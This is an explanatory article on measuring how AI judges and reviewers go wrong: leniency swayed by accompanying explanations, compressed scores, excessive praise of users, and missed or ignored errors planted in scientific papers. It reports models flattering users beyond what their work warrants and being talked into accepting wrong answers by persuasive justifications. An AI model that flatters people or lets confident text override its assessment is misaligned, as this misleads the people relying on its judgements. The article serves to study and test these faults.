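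The shift also affected verdicts that had seemed firm. Judges had called some wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when they saw the answers alone. They accepted 36% to 39% of these when a plausible explanation was included, and 10% when the explanation was vacuous.

The controls help rule out the idea that any accompanying text makes judges more lenient. Vacuous explanations made them very slightly stricter, and mismatched ones made all 14 judges much stricter. A mismatched explanation is not evidence of whether the answer fits the image, yet the judges rejected over half the correct answers that came with one. They seem to have been judging the explanation instead of the answer. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was about the same in every condition, and the text mainly changed how many answers they accepted.

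Two judges resisted, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly reacted to what the explanations said. Its criterion rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with every plausible explanation and by the same amount with the vacuous one, and mismatched explanations affected it less than they affected any other judge. It was also the best of the 14 at telling right answers from wrong when it saw the answers alone, but one model is not enough evidence that good discriminability protects a judge. GPT-5.6 Luna's discriminability rose by 0.22 to 0.50 with plausible explanations. It also rose by 0.29 with vacuous ones, so the useful content of the explanations can't be the whole reason. Luna's resistance did not extend to a separate set of questions about locating objects in pictures, where plausible explanations made it more lenient.

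Cai and colleagues ran the judges at the lowest reasoning setting each company offered, and the average judge was weak on these questions even without explanations. More careful judges might therefore be harder to sway. But even on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly themselves 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

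Accompanying text can also make judges reject more good work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the judges could always see a review that revealed the problem. When increasingly detailed accounts of how the recommending assistant had supposedly checked its work were added, the judges still rejected nearly all the bad recommendations, but the share of good ones they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

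Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the criterion, since d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. That estimate is fragile because the judges rejected nearly 100% of bad recommendations, so d' depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. The raw rates still show that the judges became stricter with good work, partly because the reviews did not say which restaurant they described. Adding that label greatly reduced wrongful rejections, but in three of the five models they still rose as the accounts became more detailed. The other two, both Claude models, barely reacted to the accounts.

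The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly when an explanation makes a judge more lenient or stricter. But they give testers good reason to submit decoys with whatever normally accompanies the work, such as a cover letter or an account of the author's checks. A result for proposals submitted alone may not hold for proposals with a confident justification.

### Why calibration and reliability can miss leniency

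Researchers often assess AI models by calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't require any ability to tell good from bad. In the example pool, where 81% of proposals are sound, a reviewer that gave every proposal an 81% chance of being sound would be perfectly calibrated but would give authors no information about which proposals are sound.

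Cacioli compared calibration with signal detection measures on 5,000 trivia questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was better calibrated than Mistral-7B-Instruct, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.089 against 0.112. But Mistral's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones more clearly, scoring 1.97 against Llama's 1.39 on a version of d' that allows for distributions of unequal width. Mistral also had a lower threshold for high confidence. Cacioli concludes that Mistral needs a different threshold rather than more ability.

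The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Mistral's score depended on how Cacioli grouped the confidence values, and a grouping that Cacioli considers more reliable gave a score between 1.45 and 1.59. Llama does better, 77% to 71%, on a measure that assumes no particular curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example shows that calibration and discriminability are different properties, but not which model discriminates better.

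Reliability coefficients are another tempting substitute because they need no items of known quality. Examiners use them to check whether the parts of a test give consistent results. Zhu (2026) examined one called KR-20 in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short answers to science questions contained each of the ten points on a checklist. Zhu had built the answers from known points, so the correct verdicts were certain. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model gave credit for 10.4% of missing points and denied credit for only 0.1% of those present. Its J was about 0.9, so it was a good judge, but almost all its errors were lenient.

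KR-20 showed no sign of this. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The formula explains why:

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × [1 − Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *s*²].

*K* is the number of points on the checklist, *p* is the share of answers that received credit for a given point, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. The sum runs over all the points. Every term comes from the judge's own verdicts, so the formula does not measure whether those verdicts are correct.

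KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that erred as often as Haiku 4.5 could get a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how widely the quality of the answers varied. A lenient judge can therefore look more reliable than an excellent one if the answers it graded varied more in quality.

The near-perfect match between the two coefficients was partly luck. If Haiku 4.5 had made the same number of errors of each kind at random, its KR-20 would have averaged 0.47, but its errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised the coefficient. With usable verdicts on only 13 questions, the true difference could be as large as 0.07 in either direction. But a larger difference would be no more helpful, since judge errors can raise or lower the coefficient.

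Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly gives and wrongly denies credit, both overall and for each checklist point. Here, five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a sensible place to start.

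## Measuring whether praise and scores rise with quality

Many judges give a mark out of ten or write a few encouraging paragraphs without formally accepting or rejecting the work, so the tester has no approval rates to compare. The tester can still check whether the marks or praise rise with the quality of the work, and by how much.

Suppose the city asks its AI reviewer to score proposals from 0 to 10 instead of approving or rejecting them. The tester submits five proposals that experts have rated 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on the same scale.

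| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| AI reviewer's score | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.4 |

The reviewer ranks the proposals correctly, but the best scores only 0.6 points higher than the worst. This is score compression, where scores vary much less than the items' quality.

### Order, slope and noise

Rank correlation measures whether the judge gets the order right. The tester ranks the items by quality and again by the judge's score, and takes the difference *d* between each item's two places. For *n* items without ties, the correlation is

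1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders match, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The example reviewer gets a 1. If it had swapped the two best proposals, it would have got 0.9.

The slope measures how much the score rises for each extra point of quality. If *q* is an item's quality, *s* is its score, and *q̄* and *s̄* are the averages, then

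slope = Σ (*q* − *q̄*)(*s* − *s̄*) / Σ (*q* − *q̄*)².

For the five proposals, the slope is 3/40, or 0.075. A judge that used the scale as the experts do would have a slope of 1, and one that gave everything the same score would have a slope of 0. Leniency alone doesn't lower the slope, because a judge that adds one point to every expert score still has a slope of 1. The example reviewer is lenient, with an average score of 8.1 compared with the experts' 5, and its scores are also compressed.

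This reviewer is still useful for choosing the best two proposals out of five, or for deciding which ones an official should read first. It doesn't work with a pass mark chosen in advance, since a mark of 6 lets every proposal through. It also misleads authors, because proposal B's author gets an 8.0 for work that experts rate 3. If the city averages its scores with those of a human reviewer who uses the whole scale, the human's scores will determine almost every ranking. If next year's proposals are two points better, the average score will rise by only 0.15, which an official could easily overlook.

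Rounding can erase even the ranking. All five scores round to 8, so a reviewer limited to whole numbers would have given every proposal the same score. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) notes that when a model's score range is narrow, only large differences in quality show up in its scores. With a slope of 0.075 and steps of 0.1, two proposals must differ by about 1.3 points of quality to guarantee different scores.

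The ranking also depends on how repeatable the scores are. Retest noise is the difference between two scores that one judge gives to the same unchanged item. To summarise it, the tester scores each item twice, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. The third measure is then

gap-to-noise ratio = (average score of good items − average score of weak items) / typical retest difference.

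Proposals D and E average 8.35 and A and B average 7.90, a gap of 0.45. If two scores for the same proposal typically differ by 0.1, the ratio of the gap to this noise is 4.5. If they typically differ by 0.5, it is 0.9. When the noise follows a bell curve, this ratio determines the chance that one reading each will correctly rank a good and a weak item separated by that gap. Correct ranking is almost certain at a ratio of 4.5 and has an 82% chance at 0.9. With the larger noise, D and E would be ranked correctly only 58% of the time, so the perfect ranking in the table would have been partly luck.

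Averaging four readings of each proposal makes the scores steadier by halving the noise, but it doesn't change the slope, so the scores are no easier for an author to interpret.

A ratio can look much better than it should if the noise is measured wrongly. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) repeated a large set of AI judgements, but the software that passed requests to the models returned saved copies of earlier replies 99.8% of the time. These copies made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand caught the problem because each reply had an identification number.

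Noise also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary at random. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. The variance estimates imply that two scores from one judge for the same essay typically differed by about 61 points out of 1,000. The differences the judges agreed on between essays were typically about 166 points, or 2.7 times as large. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the noise, depending on the model. If a judge has no noise, the ratio of its quality differences to its noise is infinite, even if it gives good work only a hundredth of a point more than weak work. For such a judge, the tester can score a harmlessly edited copy of each item instead of an identical one, and use the differences in score as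 the noise.

Finally, the ratio depends on the test items. Proposals A and E are 0.6 points apart, while B and D are 0.3 apart, so choosing the more extreme pair would double the ratio without changing the judge. Zhu found the same weakness in reliability coefficients. Two judges' ratios are comparable only if both scored the same items on the same scale.

### How much AI judges compress their scores

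AI models often compress the scale when they mark school essays. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open models score 1,000 essays by American students on a scale of 1 to 6, and every model compressed it. Essays that people had scored 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that people had scored 1 received 2.15, so a five-point difference between human scores shrank to 1.85 points.

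These models clustered their scores in the middle of the scale, whereas the example reviewer's scores cluster near the top. Twelve of the 18 scored lower than people on average. A model can also compress its scores and still have almost the same average as people. Kimi-K2.6 averaged only 0.01 points below the human raters because it marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low.

Rangel and Davalos criticise summarising a judge with one agreement figure. A model that adds a point to every essay's score and a model that pulls every score towards the middle can get similar figures, but subtracting a constant corrects only the first. Rank correlation ignores how lenient or harsh a judge is. In Sunkavalli's study, all 12 models' scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, although the most generous model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged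 189 points below.

A slope below 1 can come from errors in the human scores as well as from a fault in the judge. Some essays that received a 6 were really 5s that the marker overrated, so a second marker, however good, will on average score the essays marked 6 lower. At the bottom of the scale, where some essays were underrated, the second marker will on average score higher. Even an excellent judge's scores will therefore look compressed when the tester compares them with one person's scores.

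Sunkavalli separated the two effects using four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. He used the first person's scores to classify essays as strong or weak and compared the models' scores with the second person's, so a chance error by the first couldn't distort the result. Compression remained in two of the sets, was absent from the third and reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long stories. On the Brazilian essays, which had only one human score each, the models' scores had averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest. Sunkavalli treats those figures as upper limits.

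Another way to allow for human error is to calculate the slope between two human raters. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), this slope was only 0.50, while the AI judges' slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The judges' shortfall is larger than the difference between these figures, because their slopes used the two raters' combined label. That label contains less error than one person's rating, so a judge as good as a single rater should have scored above 0.50.

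Human graders can also reward the wrong thing. Rangel and Davalos found that people's scores correlated with essay length at 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the typical model. Some of the models' apparent compression may therefore come from giving long essays less extra credit. Longer essays by schoolchildren are probably somewhat better, so it is hard to say how much of the difference counts against the models.

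*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing the range of numbers offered to a judge changes its scores, even after converting them to a common scale, and that more capable judges are generally less sensitive to this. The language of the evaluation also affected scores. On one unusual scale, judges gave the top mark about a third of the time in English but only 14% of the time in Chinese. A slope measured on one scale in one language may therefore not hold on another scale or in another language.

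### Measuring excess praise

Written praise has no ready-made scale, so the tester has to build one. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this in three steps.

They first measure how much praise a response contains. An AI model reads each sentence and decides whether it praises the user as a person ("You're brilliant"), the user's way of working, or the result ("That's a strong argument"). Sympathy and encouragement don't count unless they include a positive evaluation, so "I understand why you feel that way" is not praise. The model then grades each sentence of praise by comparing it with seven examples of increasing warmth, and the researchers convert the grade to a number *m* between 0 and 1. The observed praise *P* of each type is the sum of its grades:

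*P* = Σ *m*.

The second step estimates the warranted praise *W*, which depends on how far the contribution exceeds what one would expect from that user. *V* is the quality of the contribution from 0 to 1. For a maths question, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0, while a moral argument gets its score on a marking guide. *E* is the score one would expect from that user, which GPT-5.4 estimates from the user's background and some sample questions. The formula is an S-shaped curve:

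*W* = *α* / [1 + *e*^(−*β*₀ − *β*₁(*V* − *E*))].

Two of the researchers labelled the praise in 1,000 responses as warranted or excessive, and the team used part of this set to fit the curve. The fitted values were *α* = 3.22, *β*₀ = −1.34 and *β*₁ = 4.23 for all three types of praise.

In the third step, only the excess *X* counts:

*X* = max(0, *P* − *W*).

The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three types, with fitted weights between 0.15 and 0.33.

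Suppose the AI reviewer comments on a mediocre proposal with a quality of 0.4. Two sentences praise the proposal, with grades of 0.5 and 0.7, so *P* is 1.2. If the author is an experienced researcher with an expected score of 0.8, *V* − *E* is −0.4 and the formula gives a warranted praise of 0.15. The excess is 1.05, which adds between 0.16 and 0.35 to the final score, depending on the weight. During fitting, the researchers pushed the scores of responses with excessive praise above 0.05 and other scores towards zero, so this response would clearly count as excessive. If the author is a school pupil with an expected score of 0.1, *V* − *E* is +0.3 and the warranted praise is 1.55, so the same comments contain no excess.

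Because *W* depends only on the difference between quality and expectation, an expert's excellent proposal and a beginner's poor one warrant equal praise if each is what one would expect from its author. A test of whether praise rises with quality should therefore keep the author the same and vary the work. The score also does not count too little praise as an error, so a judge that never praised anything would get zero, the best possible score.

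### Where models praise too much

Vennemeyer and colleagues applied the measure to four models and found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied much more by subject than by model. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 1.3% on economics, but 41.9% on moral reasoning. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek 67.7%.

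The researchers' own labels for Claude and GPT-5.4 show a similar pattern.

| Subject | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Chemistry | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| School mathematics | 17.0% | 2.8% |
| Moral reasoning | 29.6% | 49.6% |
| Profound-sounding sentences | 25.0% | 26.2% |

Claude's rate on moral reasoning is 12 points lower here than under the formula. The labels cover far fewer responses, so the two rates needn't match exactly. The contrast between subjects is more trustworthy than any single rate.

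Most of the excessive praise called ordinary work insightful, nuanced or sophisticated. Praise for completing a task was excessive much less often. This fits the difference between subjects, since an economics question has a right answer that limits what a model can plausibly praise, while almost any moral argument can pass for "nuanced". Adding "What do you think?" to the same contribution also raised the rate of excessive praise for all four models, and nearly doubled Qwen's, from 20.4% to 37.7%.

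Praise was compressed in the same way as scores. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's responses into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. Average warranted praise rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but average observed praise stayed between 0.43 and 1.87. The 200-fold figure deserves some caution because the human labels do little to determine the top of the curve. Once warranted praise exceeds observed praise, the excess is zero no matter how much higher warranted praise goes. The narrow range of observed praise doesn't depend on the curve in this way.

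The researchers tested how well their measure separates responses that people labelled excessive from the rest. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen excessive response scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Their measure reached 0.919, while GPT-5.4 reached only 0.700 when it saw the whole conversation and rated the praise from 1 to 5. Counting the flattery evidently works much better than asking a good model whether a response is too flattering.

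Adding up the praise, without adjusting for the user or the work, already reached 0.851. Most of the advantage over GPT-5.4 therefore came from grading sentences one at a time, and the rest came from estimating how much praise was warranted. The comparison also favoured the new measure, because the team had fitted it, but not GPT-5.4, to the same two people's judgements.

### Whose standard of excess?

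People disagree about how much praise is too much. A primary-school teacher may consider constant encouragement part of the job, while a surgeon may find it insulting, and customs vary between countries. A test for excess praise could therefore just measure how far a model departs from two researchers' taste.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this by asking two American schoolteachers, each with over 30 years in the classroom, to label responses as appropriate or excessive. The teachers received a definition of praise but no training in the researchers' method. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.581, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.454, while the two researchers agreed with each other at 0.742. The teachers evidently recognised the same general fault, but often used a different threshold for calling a response excessive.

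The researchers accept that no universal threshold exists, but reply that their standard is at least explicit and adjustable, because it is a few published numbers that anyone can refit to another group's labels. A plain AI judge also has a standard, but nobody can inspect it. This is a good answer to the charge of hiding a value judgement inside a measurement. However, a company still has to choose whose labels to use, and a different choice would change the headline rates.

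Without refitting, the measure reached an AUROC of 0.843 on the teachers' labels, down from 0.919 but still above the GPT-5.4 judge (0.699) and observed praise alone (0.758). The 0.843 is stronger evidence than the 0.919 because the teachers' judgements played no part in building the measure. However, two teachers from one country are a small sample of opinions about praise.

### Meaningless sentences

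Meaningless sentences avoid some of this dispute, since few people would defend calling them profound. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and several smaller models the randomly generated sentences that Pennycook and colleagues had shown to people. On the same five-point scale, GPT-4 rated them 3.70 on average, and people rated them 2.56.

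GPT-4 also overrated the motivational quotations and the mundane facts, by about as much as it overrated the vacuous sentences. Its ratings still rose and fell with people's from one sentence to the next, so its main fault was leniency. Most of the other models overrated the vacuous sentences in particular, which is closer to indiscriminate approval. One model, Tk-Instruct, underrated everything. Adding a few rated examples to the instructions brought GPT-4's ratings of vacuous sentences down to the human level without affecting its ratings of the other two types. Asking it to reason step by step made no difference.

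These models are now very old, but the problem has not gone away. In 2026 results from Vennemeyer and colleagues, people found excessive praise in about a quarter of the responses to such sentences from both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. We can't tell from these figures whether models have improved, because one study measured average ratings and the other measured the share of responses with too much praise. The later study also had the user say "I came up with this statement which I think is profound", so some of the praise may have come from deference to the user rather than a failure to notice that the sentence was empty.

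### Forced rankings and fixed budgets of top marks

If a judge gives most items similar scores, the tester can instead ask it which of two items is better. This removes leniency, because the judge can't approve both. Anand found that it also makes judges agree more. When nine AI judges scored chatbots' answers one at a time from 0 to 5, they persistently disagreed about which chatbots were good. Even with unlimited questions, a single judge's reliability could not have exceeded 0.60 to 0.79, depending on the set of questions, where 1 is perfect. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.986. The nine included some deliberately weak or outdated judges, which exaggerates the gain. With only the six current judges, the limits for scoring were between 0.80 and 0.93.

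Choosing between two answers also introduced an error. A chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one chatbot the difference was 25 points. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results balances this out, but doubles the number of comparisons.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the items are. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models 29 questions, each with two good answers, and repeated every judgement 50 times. When the models scored the answers separately, the two answers' scores differed on average by only 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other. When the models had to pick the better answer, they usually favoured one fairly consistently, and only 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce a winner even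 when the preference is weak or non-existent. Another possible explanation is that the scores averaged over 9 out of 10, which left little room for a real difference to show.

A ranking, like any side-by-side comparison, also doesn't show whether the top item is good. The five example proposals would keep the same order if experts had rated them 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4.

Capping the number of top marks is a milder way to force distinctions. From autumn 2027, Harvard will limit A grades in most undergraduate courses to 20% of the class plus four students, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026). That allows 24 As in a class of 100 and six in a class of ten. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026), a professor who dislikes exam anxiety, supports the cap anyway because the share of As in philosophy courses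 had risen from 30% to 66% in about a decade and grades were on course to become meaningless.

*Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (The Harvard Crimson editorial board, 2026) makes the main objection to the cap, which is that a common standard is not the same as a common distribution. Some advanced courses admit only outstanding students, and the cap will deny many of them the grade that the same work would earn elsewhere. An AI reviewer would have the same problem if it had to give top marks to exactly two proposals in every ten. It would reward two in a terrible batch and turn down several good ones in an excellent batch. The share of top marks would then not show whether proposals were improving.

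A budget for top scores may also just shift the crowding to the next score down. Rinard wants everyone who does truly excellent work to get at least an A-minus, but this could lead to everybody getting an A-minus. Similarly, an AI reviewer allowed only two 10s might give the other eight proposals a 9.

A budget for top marks also doesn't make the judge better at recognising quality. Suppose the reviewer must give top marks to 20 of 100 proposals, and 19 of the 100 are weak. If it chose at random, it would give top marks to about four weak proposals, yet it would look as selective as a careful judge. If planted weak items receive top marks as often as the sound proposals do, the budget has reduced the number of top marks without making them more informative.

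## What planted errors show about AI reviewers of scientific papers

Scientific papers are unusually good material for testing an AI judge. Some large conferences publish their reviews, so a tester can compare a model's score for a paper with the scores human experts gave it. Papers also tend to state an important result several times, such as in the abstract, the text and a table. The tester can change one of these and not the others, so a careful reader can catch the error from the paper alone. New papers appear constantly, so the tester can choose ones that came out after a model's training ended. If a paper was in the training data, the model may have memorized the correct number or how well people received the paper.

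The tester also has to check which version of each paper the model reads. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes the final version of accepted papers but the original version of rejected ones. Authors usually improve their papers after the reviews, so a judge that responded only to polish could appear to recognise quality. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) searched the Internet Archive for the versions of accepted papers that the human reviewers had seen, and recovered only 16.

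### Almost the same score for every paper

Alharbi had two publicly downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. The sample consisted of 50 papers that human reviewers had clearly liked (average score 6.8), 50 they had clearly disliked (3.4), 50 in between (5.4) and 15 of the recovered copies. When the models read the text without the figures, their average for every group was between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10. That is a slope of at most about 0.06 against the human scores, so these models were lenient and severely compressed their scores.

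Chance errors in the human scores can explain only a small part of this contrast, because each of the 150 papers chosen by score had at least three human reviews.

Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor, reading each paper and its reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6 did exactly as well. Since the models' scores averaged 7 or more in every group, that rule must accept nearly every paper.

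Showing the models the figures raised the scores they gave by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Qwen and 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral. It did not help them tell the groups apart. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had never received.

Both models are old, and newer ones don't all differ from human reviewers in the same direction. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared 12 models on papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large conference. Most rated the papers higher than people had, by as much as 2.43 points, but GPT-5.4 and its smaller version rated them lower.

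### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

To test whether the models could detect errors, Alharbi inserted 145 into 55 of the papers. An abstract might claim a 2.5-fold increase in speed when the results section still reported 2.25. A review got credit only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong. In ordinary reviews, the two models found 12.1% of the errors. The BMJ's human reviewers found about a third of the major errors in their papers, but the two sets of errors are too different for a close comparison.

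The models found some kinds of error much more often than others. Pixtral caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It caught 36% of the altered numbers from the text alone, while Qwen caught 1%. Neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

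When instructed to check numbers against tables and claims against figures, the models found 22.2% of the errors, evidently including some that they normally overlooked. The study counted only planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the new instructions also led to more false complaints.

A reviewer might reasonably ignore some of these errors because they are small. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used errors that are harder to justify ignoring, because each one undermines a central claim of the paper. They had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert the errors into papers accepted at ICML, a third large conference, producing 713 papers with planted errors. Five models then each listed up to ten passages that might contain an error, starting with the most serious.

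When the models could list up to ten passages per paper, GPT 5 did best, finding the planted error in 39.1% of papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 19.8%. Part of that gap exists because GPT 5 typically listed nine passages and Gemini only four. With three passages each, GPT 5 found the error in 19.2% of papers and Gemini in 15.7%. Every model's first passage contained the error in less than 10% of papers.

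These rates are a poor guide to how many ordinary errors AI reviewers miss. Xi and colleagues discarded easy errors, including any that the model could find again after writing them, and only about 5% of the errors GPT 5 wrote passed all the filters. The papers may also contain genuine mistakes, so some guesses counted as wrong may have been right. On the other hand, the models had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because they were instructed to look for errors.

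Newer models do much better on less selective tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. With long, detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors in the machine-learning papers and 61.3% of those in the astrophysics papers. Most of the AI reviewers had false-positive rates below 10% on undamaged copies, so the good results did not come from reviewers objecting to everything.

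The share of errors found varied widely between models. When given a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's rate but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Two small open models built for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. One of them had been trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews, so learning to write like a reviewer evidently doesn't teach a model to check papers for errors.

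Even the best AI reviewers have trouble noticing what is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best of 11 reviewing set-ups, again based on GPT-5.5, found 71. Together the set-ups found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these was a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. The best set-up also made about 51 comments per paper, and nobody checked how many were right.

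AI reviewers generally notice serious errors more often than minor ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers and classified each by how many steps separated it from a main claim. Their system reads a paper in three passes before writing a review. When it could write four reviews, it caught 73% of the contradictions of a main claim but only 21% of those four steps away from one. Three earlier systems caught 6% to 7% of all the contradictions.

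The same system did worse on genuine errors. Teo and colleagues also tested it on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn with a note explaining the problem. It identified that exact problem in 16% of the papers, or 26% counting similar complaints. Planted contradictions may be easier to find because they interrupt the text, and human readers thought about a third of a small sample did. But the withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics and were often longer, and their notes could be vague, so the tests differ in more than whether the errors were real.

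### Quoting a wrong number without lowering the score

A reviewer can also mention a flaw and give the paper the same score anyway. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, looked for this in 60 papers posted after their models' training had ended. They prepared five versions of each:

- the original
- a copy with one wrong number in the text
- a copy with five wrong numbers
- a copy that left out those five numbers
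- a copy without the experiments section or any tables.

The wrong numbers usually differed from the true ones by two to four points, and the rest of the paper still showed or implied the true values. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the largest) reviewed each version in a fresh conversation and scored it from 0 to 100, where 50 meant a typical submission.

When the paper contained five wrong numbers, each model quoted at least one of them in 92% to 98% of its reviews. The scores hardly changed, as the table shows.

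| Average drop from the original's score | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Five numbers left out | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| No experiments section or tables | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| *For comparison: average difference between two reviews of the original* | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Five wrong numbers lower Haiku's and Sonnet's scores by less than the retest noise in the bottom row. The drops are real, since the 95% intervals for all three models exclude zero, but they show up only in averages over many papers, so an author who gets one review can't see them. The ratio of the average drop to the noise is about 0.4 for Haiku, 0.3 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. If the noise follows a bell curve and every paper loses the average amount, then with one review of each version, Opus would score the original higher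 about nine times in ten, and Haiku and Sonnet only about two times in three.

The quotation rates are weaker evidence that reviewers noticed the errors than they look. Nguyen and Bagci counted a wrong number as quoted if it appeared anywhere in a review's summary, weaknesses or questions. This would include a reviewer who wrote "the method reaches 84.8% accuracy" in the summary without suspecting an error. The planted numbers were all measured results that appeared more than once in the paper, and summaries tend to repeat such results. Reviews of the originals rarely contained the wrong values, which rules out coincidence but doesn't show that reviewers noticed the errors. It would be better to compare the quotation rates with how often reviews of the originals quoted the true values of the same numbers.

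The figure also depends on the reviewer having five chances to quote an error. When a paper contained only one wrong number, 57% of Haiku's reviews quoted it, compared with 62% of Sonnet's and 72% of Opus's.

An earlier pilot gives clearer evidence that the models can recognise the damage. When a model saw the original and the copy with five wrong numbers side by side, it preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs, and the reasons it gave showed that it had compared the two and checked the arithmetic. But a side-by-side comparison doesn't show that the models would find the wrong numbers without the original.

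### Should a few wrong numbers cost more?

A reasonable defence of the AI reviewers is that five small mistakes shouldn't lower a paper's score much. The correct values were still available elsewhere, and a human expert might ask for five corrections without changing the score. The results from the versions with wrong or missing numbers can't rule this out.

The version without experiments or tables still makes all the paper's claims but no longer contains the evidence for them, so no sensible standard would rate it as highly as the original. Haiku scored the two within a tenth of a point of each other. Since removing all the evidence barely changed its score, Haiku's small penalty for wrong numbers can't reflect a considered view that they matter little. A reviewer who suspected that the file had lost some pages by accident would have reason to withhold a score rather than give the usual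 one.

The defence partly succeeds for Opus. It took off 6.3 points for the missing evidence, about three times its retest noise, and 3.3 for the five wrong numbers, a fairly serious penalty relative to the largest it gave. Its main fault is that it compresses scores, since removing every experiment and table should lower a paper's score by much more than six points in 100.

These reviewers weren't especially lenient. In another pilot, Haiku and Sonnet gave most papers a 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, and removing the experiments barely changed their scores, so Nguyen and Bagci switched to the longer scale.

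The study's main test also depended on the missing evidence. Before collecting any reviews, Nguyen and Bagci had planned to check whether five wrong numbers lowered a paper's score by the same amount as five missing ones, to within three points. A reviewer that gave every paper a 30 would pass this test, so they added a positive control, a change so large that a working reviewer has to respond to it. A model's result would count only if removing the experiments and tables lowered the score by at least ten points.

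No model reached ten. Opus met the three-point requirement, but the researchers reported the test as inconclusive, as their own rule required. The failed control is more informative than the planned comparison would have been, because it shows how little these scores depend on the evidence in a paper.

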